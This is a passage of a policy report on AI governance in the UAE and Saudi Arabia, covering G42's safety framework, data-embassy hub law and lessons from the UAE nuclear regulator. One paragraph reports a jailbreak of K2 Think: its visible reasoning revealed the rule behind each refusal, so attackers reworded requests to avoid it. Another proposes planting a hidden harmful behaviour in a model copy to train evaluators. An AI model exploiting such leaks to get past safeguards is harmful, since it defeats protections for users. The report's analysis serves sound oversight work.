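K2-V2's training run used half the computation of the European Union's threshold for systemic risk and a twentieth of South Korea's threshold of 10^26 operations. G42 could repeat the run in about 40 hours on the 35,000 chips that Washington has allowed it to buy. K2-V2 was therefore well short of a frontier model. But people who have trained a model of this size know how runs fail and how data shape a model's behaviour, and a developer would find it hard to mislead them about either. They would give a regulator some of the absorptive capacity it needs. Some of them may not live in the UAE, because the institute behind the model also has laboratories in California and Paris.

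The university released K2-V2's training code and records of its training history along with the weights, which makes the model unusually good for practicing evaluation. For example, one group could secretly train a harmful behavior into a copy and ask trainee evaluators to find it. The trainees would learn white-box testing without needing anything from OpenAI.

MBZUAI researchers also work on safety. With colleagues elsewhere, they built Do-Not-Answer, a set of 939 requests that a responsible model should refuse, and later a much larger Arabic set. Their Libra-Leaderboard project ranks models by how far they fall from a perfect score on both safety and ability. A model that scores 0.7 on each ranks above one that scores 0.9 on safety and 0.5 on ability, even though their averages are the same, because its distance from a perfect score is 0.42 rather than 0.51. This limits how far a developer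 can climb the table by improving ability alone.

Tests of this kind mostly measure whether a model refuses requests rather than what it could do if it complied. The Arabic tests might still be the UAE's best argument for joining the international network of AI institutes.

An incident in September 2025 suggests that local testing still needed improvement. MBZUAI and G42 had just released K2 Think, a model that showed users its reasoning. Adversa AI, a security company, reported that it bypassed the model's safeguards within hours. When the model refused a request, its reasoning revealed which rule it was applying, so an attacker could reword the request to avoid that rule and try again. Showing the reasoning is useful to researchers, which made this a hard trade-off, but an experienced team of attackers would probably have found the weakness before release.

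K2 Think was a joint project with G42, which points to a recruitment problem. The people best able to check G42's work have often worked with G42 or hope to. A regulator could hire them, as regulators elsewhere hire from industry, but in such a small community it would be hard to find a reviewer with no connection to the company under review.

### G42's safety framework

G42 published safety rules for its own models, the Frontier AI Safety Framework, in February 2025. It had help from METR and from SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists G42 among twelve developers that have published a policy of this kind, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

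The framework uses thresholds to set stricter safeguards for riskier models. G42 evaluates a model throughout its life for abilities that would help someone develop a biological weapon or automate a cyberattack, and may later add autonomous operation and manipulation. Safeguards against misuse have four levels. The first consists of basic measures, the second includes real-time monitoring and prompt filtering, the third includes phased release and adversarial testing, and the fourth requires "maximum safety protocols". The model's weights have four parallel levels of protection. At the lowest, G42 might publish the weights, while at the third it encrypts them and requires several people to approve access.

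G42's governance board investigates breaches of the framework and decides how it applies. The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern* (2025) reports that Andrew Jackson, the company's chief responsible AI officer, leads the board. The other three members named at the launch are G42's head of technology risk, general counsel and head of responsible AI, so all four work for the company. G42 also promised internal audits, annual external reviews and a transparency report. The external reviews could be valuable, but G42 chooses the reviewer, and no Emirati regulator has an announced role in checking the results.

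SaferAI later scored all twelve policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), using 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%, and Anthropic scored highest. G42's framework, like all the others, therefore falls well short of these standards. The researchers assessed written commitments, not what companies do in practice, and SaferAI had helped to write the G42 framework it was scoring.

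They mainly object that the policies give companies too much discretion. When a policy promises action "as appropriate", an outsider can't easily tell whether the company has broken it. This matters most where a policy has legal force. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, and the European Union's code of practice requires signatories to submit a framework. The UAE has no such law, so G42's promises to the public are voluntary.

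The UAE could copy the Californian rule without inventing safety standards, and could apply it to any developer that uses a data centre in the country. This would fill an important gap, because G42's framework applies to G42's models, while the models at Stargate UAE will belong to OpenAI and come under OpenAI's policy. An Emirati regulator would then have to decide whether OpenAI had followed that policy. Companies write these policies vaguely, so the regulator would need good evaluators to prove a violation.

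### Owner, supplier and regulator

The same few people and companies appear on several sides of Emirati AI policy, as the table shows.

| Who | Part in the AI business | Part in rules or testing |
|---|---|---|
| Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed | Controls G42 | National security adviser, chairman of Abu Dhabi's AI council |
| Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority | Promotes the digital economy | Writes standards and checks federal bodies |
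| Cyber Security Council | Works with G42's Core42 and with Microsoft | Governs the testing lab |
| Cisco | Partner in Stargate UAE and supplier to G42 | Supplies the lab's network and some of its tests |
| Presight | G42 subsidiary that sells AI systems | Helped write the Cabinet's white paper on AI-assisted rule-making |

The council is working with Core42 and Microsoft on software security, and the three announced the next phase in October, according to Al Bayan's *مجلس الأمن السيبراني و"Core42" و"مايكروسوفت" تعزز أمن البرمجيات* (2026). Such cooperation is not improper, and Britain's security agency also works with large cloud companies. But if the lab found a serious fault in a product that ran on Core42's servers, the council would have to publish a finding against its own partner.

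Presight's role is less direct. The government presented the white paper in Davos in January 2026. A new office in the Cabinet is to use AI to track how laws affect the economy and society and to recommend changes. Middle East AI News' *UAE Cabinet approves first-of-its-kind AI regulatory ecosystem* reports that this should speed up lawmaking by as much as 70%. In Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime*, a Dubai lawyer predicts that rules would change more often if the plan succeeded.

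Presight helped design a way of making rules, not the rules for its parent company, but it could still profit by selling the government the software. A system that judges laws by their measured effects could also weaken safety rules. It would count the cost of a safety test every year but have no data on the accidents the test prevented, so it may keep recommending that officials relax the test unless they correct for this.

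### The case for close ties

Defenders of the Emirati approach can point to its speed. GovConExec reports that in May 2026 the Cabinet set a target of moving half of government services and operations to agentic AI within two years and approved training for 80,000 federal employees. The Authority followed in June and the decree-law in December. By contrast, Britain's AI Security Institute had been testing models for three years and still had no statutory right to see one.

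The state's close ties to G42 can also give it information. G42 already monitors the workloads in its data centres, and a senior official could probably get an answer from the company by phone, while a British or American regulator might need a court order. The state could second G42's engineers to the lab, borrow chips from Core42, and ask MBZUAI to start a course in model evaluation next term. If the leadership decided to set up a serious testing institute, it could very likely have the building, the budget and a first group of staff within a year.

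So far, though, the government has moved quickly mostly in using AI. The 80,000 employees will learn to work with agents, but the government has announced no comparable programme for evaluators. It has been slow to restrain private companies, as the unfinished data protection rules show. This seems to reflect its priorities more than its ability, and priorities can change quickly, especially after an accident.

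Informal requests work less well with OpenAI. Its managers are in California, and its model tests and training records presumably are too, so the UAE's informal ties to G42 don't give it access to the information an evaluator most needs. Because of those ties, if the lab declared an OpenAI model safe, foreign governments would wonder whether G42's interests had affected the verdict, even if the testers had done excellent work. Publishing the methods and letting a foreign institute repeat some of the tests would reduce that doubt, and the Cabinet could order both without a new law.

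## Saudi Arabia's plan to let foreign law apply inside its data centres

On 14 April 2025, Saudi Arabia's telecoms regulator, the Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST), published a draft Global AI Hub Law that would let a foreign state's law apply inside certain data centres in the kingdom. Lawyers call such a site a *data embassy*. Saudi Arabia would give up part of its legal authority over these sites, so a foreign developer would have less reason to fear conflicting orders from two governments. The UAE, by contrast, keeps its legal authority over the data centres on its soil, although it has not publicly used that authority on an AI developer.

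The consultation closed on 14 May 2025, and the law is still a draft. *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, a guide by the law firm CMS, says the government has not enacted it, and there seems to be no later report that it has. The "AI Basic Act" that some web pages, apparently written by machine, attribute to Saudi Arabia is South Korea's law. Saudi Arabia has no law specific to AI, and the draft would not be one. O'Connell (2025), in *KSA*, notes that the draft mentions AI only in its title and otherwise refers to "advanced technologies".

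### Humain, SDAIA and the kingdom's plans

Most of the large Saudi projects involve Humain, an AI company owned by the state's Public Investment Fund. In May 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply the fund with 18,000 advanced chips. Computer Weekly describes them as the first stage of a plan to install several hundred thousand within five years, using 500 MW. Humain has a joint venture with center3, part of the Saudi telecoms group stc, to build data centres that would start at 250 MW and grow to 1 GW, according to Okaz. Asharq Al-Awsat's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026) reports that Humain and Amazon will make up to 50 MW available in the first Saudi "AI Zone" by 2028.

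Arab News' *Kingdom seeks to attract AI companies with computing capacity, capital, market access* (2026) gives a government target of more than 14 GW, nearly three times the planned size of the Abu Dhabi campus. When the draft law came out, EnterpriseAM's *Sovereign AI data centers to land in the Kingdom* still cited an expected national capacity of 1.3 GW. Little of this capacity exists yet, and the supply of chips again depends on US approval. The 35,000 top chips that the United States has allowed Humain to buy would use half a percent of the target capacity.

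The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) leads the national AI strategy and writes most of the guidance on subjects such as generative AI, deepfakes and ethics. CMS describes this guidance as non-binding unless another law, such as the data protection law that SDAIA enforces, gives it force. In 2026 SDAIA added a National AI Risk Management Framework. *Saudi Arabia strengthens AI governance with unified risk framework* (Elshaeri, 2026) describes it as a single method for agencies and companies to identify, assess, treat and monitor AI risks. The Saudi news site Akhbaar24 calls it a guidance document, so a developer could apparently ignore it without penalty.

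SDAIA may be moving towards firmer rules. In April 2026 it opened a consultation on a Responsible AI Policy for everyone who develops, uses or publishes AI applications in the kingdom. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority closes consultation*, developers would have to design their systems for privacy, transparency and safety, and private companies would have to register. The consultancy Access Partnership sees the policy as a step towards more practical demands on companies, though not as an AI law. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy*, published in July 2026, lists the policy without the word "draft", so SDAIA may have since finalised it.

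If companies had a duty to register, SDAIA would at least know which of them were developing AI in the country. The hub law could undercut that duty, because the foreign companies with the largest clusters are the most likely to want a hub, and inside one they could argue that the Saudi policy did not apply to them.

### Private, extended and virtual hubs

In the draft, a *hub* is a data centre or a physically separate, clearly marked part of one. CST (2025) intended private hubs for foreign governments, and extended and virtual hubs for major AI and cloud companies that want to serve customers worldwide from Saudi Arabia.

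A *private hub* holds the data and services of one foreign government, which the draft calls the guest country. After signing a bilateral agreement with Saudi Arabia, the guest country runs the hub under its own law. Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with 'AI hub' law* quotes the draft as promising immunities for "the staff, premises, communications, data and technology stack". Saudi officials could enter only in an emergency such as a fire, according to O'Connell.

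In an *extended hub*, a private operator hosts its own data and services or those of its subscribers. This type would best suit a company like OpenAI. It requires an agreement between Saudi Arabia and the guest country, and a separate agreement with the operator. The guest country must guarantee that the operator complies with the relevant laws and with good international practice in data protection and cybersecurity.

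Lawyers and journalists disagree about how much Saudi law would still apply in an extended hub. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) puts the operator's services under the guest country's law. EnterpriseAM says the operator would manage the hub under Saudi law, while the guest country's law would apply to the data. According to Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025), the rules for private hubs also apply to extended hubs unless the parties agree otherwise. If so, Saudi inspectors normally could not enter an extended hub. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) finds the wording on immunities less than "crystal clear".

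A *virtual hub* needs no bilateral agreement. A company incorporated in Saudi Arabia runs it with the regulator's approval. Each customer's content comes under the law and courts of the foreign state where the customer is domiciled or incorporated, if Saudi Arabia has approved that state. The content includes any software or data the customer stores or processes, which would presumably cover the weights of a model in training. Saudi authorities would help enforce final orders from the foreign courts.

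| | Private hub | Extended hub | Virtual hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | A foreign government | An approved private operator | A Saudi-incorporated company |
| Whose law applies | The guest country's | The guest country's, at least for the data and services | The customer's home state's, for the customer's content |
| Which courts act | Probably the guest country's, under the bilateral agreement | Probably the guest country's, under the bilateral agreement | The home state's, with Saudi help in enforcement |
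| What Saudi officials may inspect | Nothing without consent, except in an emergency | Probably the same, unless the agreement gives them more | The provider's compliance records |
| How Saudi Arabia can end it | The Council of Ministers terminates the agreement | The Council of Ministers terminates the agreement | The Council of Ministers cancels the approval |

A "competent authority", which the government has yet to name, would approve the hubs, keep a register of them and monitor whether they meet international standards for data security, privacy and lawful conduct. CMS thinks this could be CST, SDAIA or another body. No summary of the draft mentions a duty to test AI models or a power to suspend a hub for a few days during an investigation.

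The Council of Ministers could end an arrangement to protect the kingdom's safety, national security or sovereignty, or if diplomatic relations broke down. Customers would then have at least 120 days to move their data out, according to Pinsent Masons. Al Tamimi & Company says that figure applies to virtual hubs, and that the bilateral agreement would set the period for other hubs.

### Who could stop a training run in an extended hub

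Suppose an American developer runs an extended hub outside Riyadh with 35,000 chips, and the United States is the guest country. Three weeks into a training run, a Saudi official hears that an early version of the model has given a tester usable instructions for growing a dangerous virus. The official wants the model independently tested and training stopped until the results are in.

The competent authority could ask the developer for a test, but it would have no announced power to require one. Its monitoring covers data security, privacy and lawful conduct, and a developer that broke no American law by training a dangerous model could argue that its conduct was lawful. If the rules for private hubs applied, officials could enter only in an emergency, and they would have to argue that a model's test answers counted as one, as a fire would.

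The official would next ask the guest country. CAISI, the American testing centre, has the staff to run the test but cannot demand the model. Washington could probably stop the run by pressing the company's managers at home or through export controls, as it did when it cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026. It had that power before there was any hub. The bilateral agreement could add Saudi consent for American officials to inspect and enforce on the site, which international law would otherwise forbid. That consent would be a real gain if the Americans wanted to use it.

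If they did not, the Saudi government would be left with termination. At the speed assumed earlier for these chips, 35,000 of them perform 3.5 × 10^19 operations per second. If the agreement allowed the hub 120 days to close and did not forbid training in that time, the developer could perform another

3.5 × 10^19 × 120 × 86,400 ≈ 3.6 × 10^26 operations,

which is more than three complete runs of 10^26. The government could still cut the electricity. Saudi Arabia would have promised to protect the hub and provide the resources it needs, but the draft also says that nothing in it prejudices the kingdom's safety or national security, so ministers would have an argument for breaking the promise. They would be using it against the United States, on the strength of a test result that they could not check.

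The developer itself could order a test or a halt at any moment and would need nobody's permission.

A different guest country would change some of these answers. Nils Rauer, a German lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons, expects that the EU's AI Act could apply in European hubs in Saudi Arabia. A Saudi official could then call the EU's AI Office, which has legal powers that CAISI lacks. But the guest country could not commit the AI Office by itself, and the two sides would have to settle whether the Act covered a model that was not sold in Europe.

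Saudi Arabia would keep a clearer right to intervene in a virtual hub, where it has no treaty partner. It could "take action" if it reasonably considered that hosting or processing a customer's content might harm the kingdom or another state. A training run for a model that helps people make pathogens might qualify. But the authority would need evidence about the model to make that judgement reasonably, and it would need evaluators and access to get that evidence.

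Another weakness of virtual hubs is that the law applied to a customer depends on where it is incorporated, so a developer might set up a subsidiary in the approved state with the weakest AI rules and rent the chips through it. The Saudi authority could prevent this by refusing to approve states with weak rules, but it would need to know enough about each state's rules to judge them.

### Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg

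The idea comes from Estonia, which runs most of its public services online and suffered large cyberattacks in 2007. In June 2017 it signed an agreement with Luxembourg to keep copies of essential state records, such as the population and land registers, in a Luxembourg government data centre. If an invasion or an attack disabled the servers at home, Estonian officials could work from the copies. Luxembourg treats the rooms much like an embassy, and its officials need Estonia's permission to enter.

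Luxembourg gives up very little under this agreement. It has no reason to read Estonia's land register, and if Estonia manages the register badly, most of the people harmed will be Estonians. Estonia owns the data, writes the law that protects it, and has every reason to apply that law. The Saudi private hub follows this precedent closely.

An extended hub would apply the same legal device to a different activity, training AI models. Nobody knows a model's abilities before it is trained, and the people it harms could be anywhere, including Saudi Arabia. The model also belongs to a company, so the guest country has to supervise the company's conduct rather than look after its own property. The guest country's government may care more about the company's success than about risks in Saudi Arabia. Estonia's experience is good evidence that a host will respect a foreign server room for years,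 but it has no bearing on whether a guest country will oversee a commercial laboratory in the host country.

### Is the bargain a good one for the host?

Supporters mainly expect the draft to attract investment. A company that already complies with American or European law would not have to learn a second system, and Clyde & Co argue that multinationals could operate in Saudi Arabia under a framework that matches their global policies. A bank in Frankfurt might also be more willing to use a Saudi data centre if German courts controlled access to its data. These are considerable advantages for Saudi Arabia, a latecomer competing with the UAE.

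Computer Weekly reported that some analysts also expected the law's embassy status to let Saudi Arabia obtain chips that American export rules then barred. But Nvidia announced its sale to the fund before the law existed, so the status was evidently not essential.

For a state with few evaluators, the most interesting argument for the plan is that the guest country would do the overseeing. Saudi Arabia would not need to build its own version of Britain's AI Security Institute if it could host companies under the law of a country that had one. The guest country might also make better decisions than an inexperienced local regulator with a stake in Humain's tenants. This assumes that the guest country can act and wants to. Under present law, American and British testers would have no more authority over developers in Riyadh than they have at home.

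Ashurst's *Saudi Arabia's Bold Move* discusses how practical the plan is. For AI safety, the difficulty is that Saudi Arabia would decide which powers to give up before it has the expertise to know which ones it needs. It might later want to inspect training records or pause a training run, but by then a treaty would limit its power to do so. Its officials would also learn less, because keeping a register of hubs teaches them little about examining developers.

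Much of this depends on the terms of the bilateral agreements, each of which Saudi Arabia would negotiate. It could ask for notice of any training run above 10^26 operations, copies of the guest country's test results, places for Saudi staff on that country's testing teams, and a right to pause a run for a week while the two governments talked. The United States might refuse, particularly if Saudi Arabia was asking for chips at the same time. Saudi Arabia could still write a minimum set of these terms into the law before enacting it, so that its negotiators could not trade them away for a larger data centre.

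## How the UAE built a nuclear regulator with foreign experts

Saudi Arabia's draft law would leave much of the oversight of foreign AI companies to their home governments. By contrast, when the UAE took up nuclear power, it kept the legal authority for itself and hired foreign experts to help exercise it. Its experience is the strongest evidence that a state can acquire expertise it lacks. In 2008 the UAE had no reactor and nobody who could license one. By 2026 four reactors at Barakah supplied about a quarter of the country's electricity, and most of the regulator's staff were Emirati.

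### A law that required permission first

The UAE government adopted a nuclear policy in April 2008. According to its *1st National Report on Measures Taken by the United Arab Emirates* (2010), an Abu Dhabi government office then began to build up both the future regulator and the future owner of the plant. William Travers started work on the regulator that year and became its first director general. MEED's *William Travers* (2013) says he was executive director for operations at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) from 1998 to 2004.

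Before passing a nuclear law, the government sent a draft to France, South Korea, Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The law of September 2009 created the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation (FANR) and forbade anyone to build or run a nuclear plant without a licence from FANR. Applicants must submit detailed evidence of safety. FANR's inspectors may enter a site at any time, and the operator must give them any information they consider necessary, including its suppliers' trade secrets.

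Under this law, no reactor could start without FANR's approval, whereas an AI developer in Abu Dhabi can begin training unless somebody stops it.

The state also owned the company that FANR would regulate, the Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation (ENEC), so the law kept FANR separate from ENEC. FANR's board members may not take part in the nuclear business, and its chairman reports to the Ministry of Presidential Affairs, which does not make energy policy. FANR has no duty to promote nuclear power, whereas the new AI Authority has to promote the digital economy. A team of foreign regulators interviewed staff at FANR and ENEC for the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to the United Arab Emirates* (2011) and found FANR's independence satisfactory. However, applicants could appeal only to FANR's own board, so the team suggested an independent body for appeals.

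### The staff and the contractors

FANR's first staff were experienced foreigners, mostly from countries with mature regulators, and young Emiratis with science degrees but no relevant experience. Each Emirati had a mentor and a work plan. FANR, ENEC and Khalifa University also ran an education programme with 166 students in the UAE and abroad, who promised to work for FANR or ENEC for five years after graduating. They could choose between the two on comparable terms, so FANR did not automatically lose its best recruits to ENEC, the company it regulated.

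The early staff figures below come from the national report and the IAEA mission. FANR announced the later figures, which appear in The National's *More Emiratis needed for UAE nuclear industry, says new chief*, Emirates 24/7, Rasheed's *76% of UAE’s nuclear regulation workforce comprises Emiratis* and Aletihad's *UAE met nuclear non-proliferation obligations, 78% of inspectors UAE nationals* (2026). The last column is calculated from the two before it.

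| Date | Staff | Emirati share | Foreign staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2010 | About 100 | Not given | Not given |
| September 2011 | 128 | 53% | 60 |
| 2015 | 186 | 57% | 80 |
| 2018 | 241 | 66% | 82 |
| About early 2025 | 254 | 76% | 61 |
| February 2026 | 245 | 79% | 51 |

The Emirati share rose at first because FANR hired more Emiratis, even as the number of foreigners also rose. That number fell only after 2018, and FANR still employed about 50 foreigners 17 years after it was founded. The 53% share for 2011 also overstates the role of Emiratis at the time, since most of them held entry-level posts.

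FANR recruited more slowly than planned. In 2011 it expected to have more than 220 staff by the end of 2012, but it had only 186 in 2015, even though the government was rich and FANR used international recruitment agencies. Putting an Emirati in charge took even longer. Christer Viktorsson, who is Swedish-Finnish, succeeded Travers in 2015. In June 2026 the president appointed Hamad Al Kaabi, an Emirati who had sat on the board since 2009, according to Gulf News' *Long-time FANR architect takes helm of UAE nuclear regulatory body*.

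FANR hired three groups of firms and institutes to supply about 18 person-years of work for its first big review, half of the total effort. The groups included organisations that also advise the American, French, German and Finnish regulators. The whole review therefore needed about 36 person-years. The hundred-odd technical staff of Britain's AI Security Institute could supply that much work in a little over four months.

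FANR made the decisions itself. It divided the review into seven technical packages, each led by a FANR employee with a contractor as counterpart. The contractor drafted an evaluation, FANR's reviewers examined it, and the board approved the final version. A chief scientist was responsible for proposing a solution when experts strongly disagreed. The IAEA team called this being an "intelligent customer", meaning a buyer that knows enough to judge what it is buying. In Cohen and Levinthal's terms, FANR gained its first absorptive capacity by employing foreign experts directly, and could then make good use of the contractors.

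### What FANR accepted from South Korea

In December 2009 ENEC chose a group led by the Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO) to build four APR1400 reactors. South Korea had permitted two reactors of the same design, Shin-Kori 3 and 4, in 2008. They became the *reference plant*, which FANR would compare with Barakah. The design derives from an American one and Korean nuclear rules resemble American rules, so FANR could base its instructions for reviewers on the NRC's.

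FANR licensed the project in stages. In February 2010 it approved the selection of a site. In July it allowed ENEC to prepare the ground and, under a separate licence, to have large components such as the reactor vessel made in South Korea. The manufacturing licence gave FANR access to the factories, and its inspectors visited the manufacturer Doosan with help from the Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety (KINS), the expert body that had reviewed the design for the Korean government.

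ENEC applied to build the first two reactors on 27 December 2010 and submitted a safety analysis of about 9,000 pages. FANR sorted its sections into two categories. It could adopt the Korean conclusions on a section if

- ENEC's documents were complete enough to judge,
- the Korean requirements met FANR's own,
- KINS had clearly explained the technical basis of its review, and
- neither the design nor the way of operating it had changed in a way that mattered for safety.

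FANR independently reviewed any section that failed one of these conditions, along with new technology, parts that contributed heavily to the overall risk, and areas where circumstances in the UAE were different. About 60% of the sections went into the first category and 40% into the second.

A change in the electricity supply shows why the differences mattered. The Korean grid alternates 60 times a second and the Emirati grid 50 times. A generator with four magnetic poles has to turn at

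120 × frequency / 4 revolutions per minute,

which is 1,800 in South Korea and 1,500 in the UAE. The engineers had to slow the turbine and also alter the pumps that push cooling water through the reactor. The Gulf is warmer than the seas around Korea, so the plant needed larger condensers. It needed sand filters in the ventilation, and thicker walls because the UAE required the buildings to withstand a large airliner.

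FANR still had to do a lot of work to accept the Korean review. KINS gave FANR its evaluation reports, and Nuclear Engineering International reports that FANR sent 1,100 requests for information to the Korean regulator and 1,600 to ENEC. About 200 people worked on the review over 18 months and produced a 2,500-page evaluation. After the Fukushima accident, which happened during the review, FANR asked ENEC to reassess the design, and ENEC proposed changes such as emergency batteries that would last 16 hours instead of eight.

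FANR issued the construction licence in July 2012 with some questions still open. It had complained of missing information and inconsistent data in the section on severe accidents, and it would review the instruments and controls in detail later. It could leave these questions open because ENEC would need another licence before loading any fuel.

Relying on KINS carried risks. The IAEA team noticed that KINS appeared in one case to be providing a service to ENEC, and warned FANR to watch for conflicts of interest. A few months after FANR issued the construction licence, South Korea disclosed that suppliers had forged quality certificates for thousands of reactor parts. In 2013 investigators found that test results for safety cables at the reference plant had been falsified, and replacing the cables delayed the plant.

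A design review could not have uncovered this fraud, because KINS could correctly conclude that a type of cable was good enough and still not know that a supplier had delivered a worse one. To protect Barakah, FANR also needed its powers to demand suppliers' records and inspect their factories.

### Why the first reactor started late

Unit 1 was due to enter commercial operation in 2017. In 2011, the IAEA team asked whether FANR could build up its staff fast enough to meet that schedule, and how people would react if FANR delayed the plant because it was not convinced the plant was safe. FANR's managers, who had not yet faced that choice, said they would not compromise safety to keep to the schedule.

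The delay came in 2017. NucNet's *UAE regulator conducting rigorous and stringent reviews* (2020) reports that it was officially meant to allow time for international assessments, compliance with safety standards and more practice for the plant's staff. ENEC also cited lessons from Shin-Kori 3. In May 2018 Nawah, the company that ENEC and KEPCO had formed to run the plant, reviewed its own readiness and postponed loading fuel until the end of 2019 or early 2020.

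FANR had some influence over this because it certifies the reactors' operators. World Nuclear News' *First Barakah operators receive regulatory certification* calls this certification a key requirement for the operating licence. The first group had 15 operators. An ENEC factsheet on the licence gives a total of 72 certified operators, 42 of them Emirati. FANR had also asked for a report on operational readiness, which World Nuclear News' *IAEA completes UAE nuclear infrastructure review* (2018) lists among the good practices another IAEA mission found.

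FANR issued the first operating licence in February 2020. By then it had reviewed a 14,000-page application, carried out more than 185 inspections and asked for about 2,000 further pieces of information, according to World Nuclear News' *Barakah 1 receives operating licence*. Commercial operation began in April 2021, about four years late.

It is unclear how much of the delay FANR caused, because the companies announced the delay and may have wanted more time anyway. But the government owned most of the project and wanted the electricity, and it still waited until the operators were ready. That is stronger evidence of FANR's independence than the wording of the law.

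FANR has continued its inspections since then, carrying out 36 at Barakah in 2025. These took almost 1,300 person-days, roughly what six people work in a year. Emiratis make up 78% of FANR's nuclear inspectors.

### What the foreign reviewers thought

The 2011 mission had 13 senior regulators from 12 countries, supported by IAEA staff. The team admired how fast the UAE had built FANR and how closely it followed international standards. They also thought the UAE made unusually good use of peer reviews, because it turned the findings into plans and carried them out.

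The team was concerned about staffing. FANR had many vacancies and risked depending on a few key people, and its high proportion of foreigners was "also a vulnerability". The team recommended that more Emiratis take senior technical posts over time, but thought it neither realistic nor desirable to replace all the foreigners.

Some of the team's sharpest criticism concerned hospitals. FANR also regulates medical radiation, which the team expected to account for about 95% of the public's exposure to man-made radiation. FANR had recently approved a radiotherapy machine before anyone inspected the installation, which the team said "was not good practice". It also had no system for recovering lost radioactive sources, and the government had not yet settled a policy on nuclear waste. The prestigious nuclear power project had received most of the attention. An AI regulator could make a similar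 mistake if it watched one famous training cluster and neglected the AI agents that ministries already use.

The IAEA later sent a follow-up mission, which found that the UAE had dealt with 43 of the 48 findings.

These reviews have limits. The IAEA sends such missions at a government's invitation, and they cannot order changes. One member of the 2011 team came from KINS and helped assess FANR's review of the reactor, although much of that review relied on KINS. Another came from the NRC, which had its own cooperation agreement with FANR. Such ties are difficult to avoid in a small profession. However, the IAEA published the report with its criticisms, so outsiders could see which problems the UAE had promised to fix.

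### How much of this could work for AI

FANR had several advantages that a state hosting frontier training mostly lacks.

| What FANR had | Does an AI host have it? | Could it get it? |
|---|---|---|
| A design that another regulator had reviewed | Rarely, because models change every few months | Partly, if foreign institutes share full test reports |
| Decades of safety standards | No | Slowly, with other states |
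| International inspectors and reviewers | No | Invited reviews could start soon, but compulsory inspection would need a treaty |
| Access to documents by law and contract | The UAE has published no such right | Yes, through a law, a lease or an agreement between governments |
| About ten years before operation | No | No, but it can hire before the cluster opens |

Access to documents would be the easiest to write into law, since the UAE has already done so for reactors. But the UAE had more bargaining power then, because it was buying four reactors and a supplier who wants a large order expects to answer questions. OpenAI is a tenant in Abu Dhabi and could train its models in Texas instead. The UAE has more of that bargaining power when it buys AI for its own ministries, and it could start by demanding test records for those products.

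The reference-plant method might also work for AI. If the UAE wanted to adopt the results of tests that Britain's AI Security Institute had run on a new model, it would need to know that its own version was the same as the one tested and that the tests met its requirements. It would also need the technical basis for the results, but the institute keeps its most dangerous test questions secret. The UAE could not properly adopt the biology results, perhaps the most important ones, unless Britain let some Emirati staff see the questions.

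The Emirati testers would then concentrate on what was different in the UAE, as FANR did with the grid and the sand. They could test the model in Arabic, or connect it to the government systems it would use. A small team could realistically do this, but keeping up with new versions would be harder. FANR spent 18 months reviewing a design that South Korea had approved in 2008, whereas OpenAI went from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 in about seven months. The team would have to review what had changed between versions and rely on earlier work for much of the rest. This is riskier with a model than with a reactor, because new training can change abilities that nobody meant to change.

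The lack of standards for AI is a more serious gap. The seawater Barakah discharges may be no more than 5°C warmer than the surrounding sea, and an inspector can check that with a thermometer. The British institute can measure how much a model helps beginners plan dangerous laboratory work, but there is no agreed figure above which a model is too dangerous to release. The people FANR hired from foreign regulators brought knowledge of limits developed over decades. AI evaluators would bring good methods, but the host would still have to decide what result was acceptable.

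IAEA inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and states that have signed safeguards agreements must let them in. A similar system for AI would need a treaty. The IAEA also reviews nuclear safety, and these reviews would be easy to copy because they require only an invitation. The UAE could invite British and Korean evaluators to examine its testing laboratory next year and publish their findings, which would cost little and might attract better staff.

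More than ten years passed between FANR's creation and its first operating licence, long enough for a student to graduate, train under a mentor and become an inspector. The first buildings of Stargate UAE took about 19 months from announcement to completion. The more useful comparison is therefore FANR's first three years, when it completed the construction review mainly with foreign expertise.

An AI host could try the same, but it would have far fewer people to choose from. FANR's nuclear safety department had 27 staff in 2011. FANR could recruit people who had spent their careers in nuclear regulation, but frontier models are too new for anyone to have spent a career testing them. Twenty-seven experienced evaluators would equal about a quarter of the British institute's technical staff, and AI companies would be trying to hire them too. The host would probably have to start with five or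 ten and have them train promising local graduates.

The UAE also had stronger reasons to build a good nuclear regulator than it has to build a body that tests AI models. A serious accident at Barakah would harm its own people first, while a model trained in Abu Dhabi could do its worst damage elsewhere. Foreign governments had to be confident in the nuclear programme before they would let their companies supply it, and the UAE gave up uranium enrichment and reprocessing to reassure them. For AI, the United States has asked the UAE to guard the chips, and the UAE has built an elaborate system for this. If Washington also made the next chip shipment depend on a competent model-testing body, the UAE would probably start recruiting staff for one.

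## Expert enclaves and foreign advisers in Gulf government

Several public bodies in the Gulf work much better than the ministries around them, including FANR, the nuclear regulator, the Saudi oil company Aramco, and the financial regulators in Dubai and Abu Dhabi. Each is an *expert enclave*, meaning that it is well staffed and shielded from the practices of the rest of the state. A Gulf government that wanted its own AI evaluators would probably set up another enclave, and the history of the existing ones suggests what it could expect.

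### Why a few state bodies work so well

Gulf rulers share oil money with their citizens mainly by giving them government jobs. Steffen Hertog, in *The political economy of reforms under Vision 2030*, reports that Saudi Arabia spent 504 billion riyals on public employees in 2019, out of total state spending of 1,048 billion. Social benefits cost only 77 billion. The average public salary was about 11,600 riyals a month, so the wage bill implies

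504 × 10^9 / (11,600 × 12) ≈ 3.6 million

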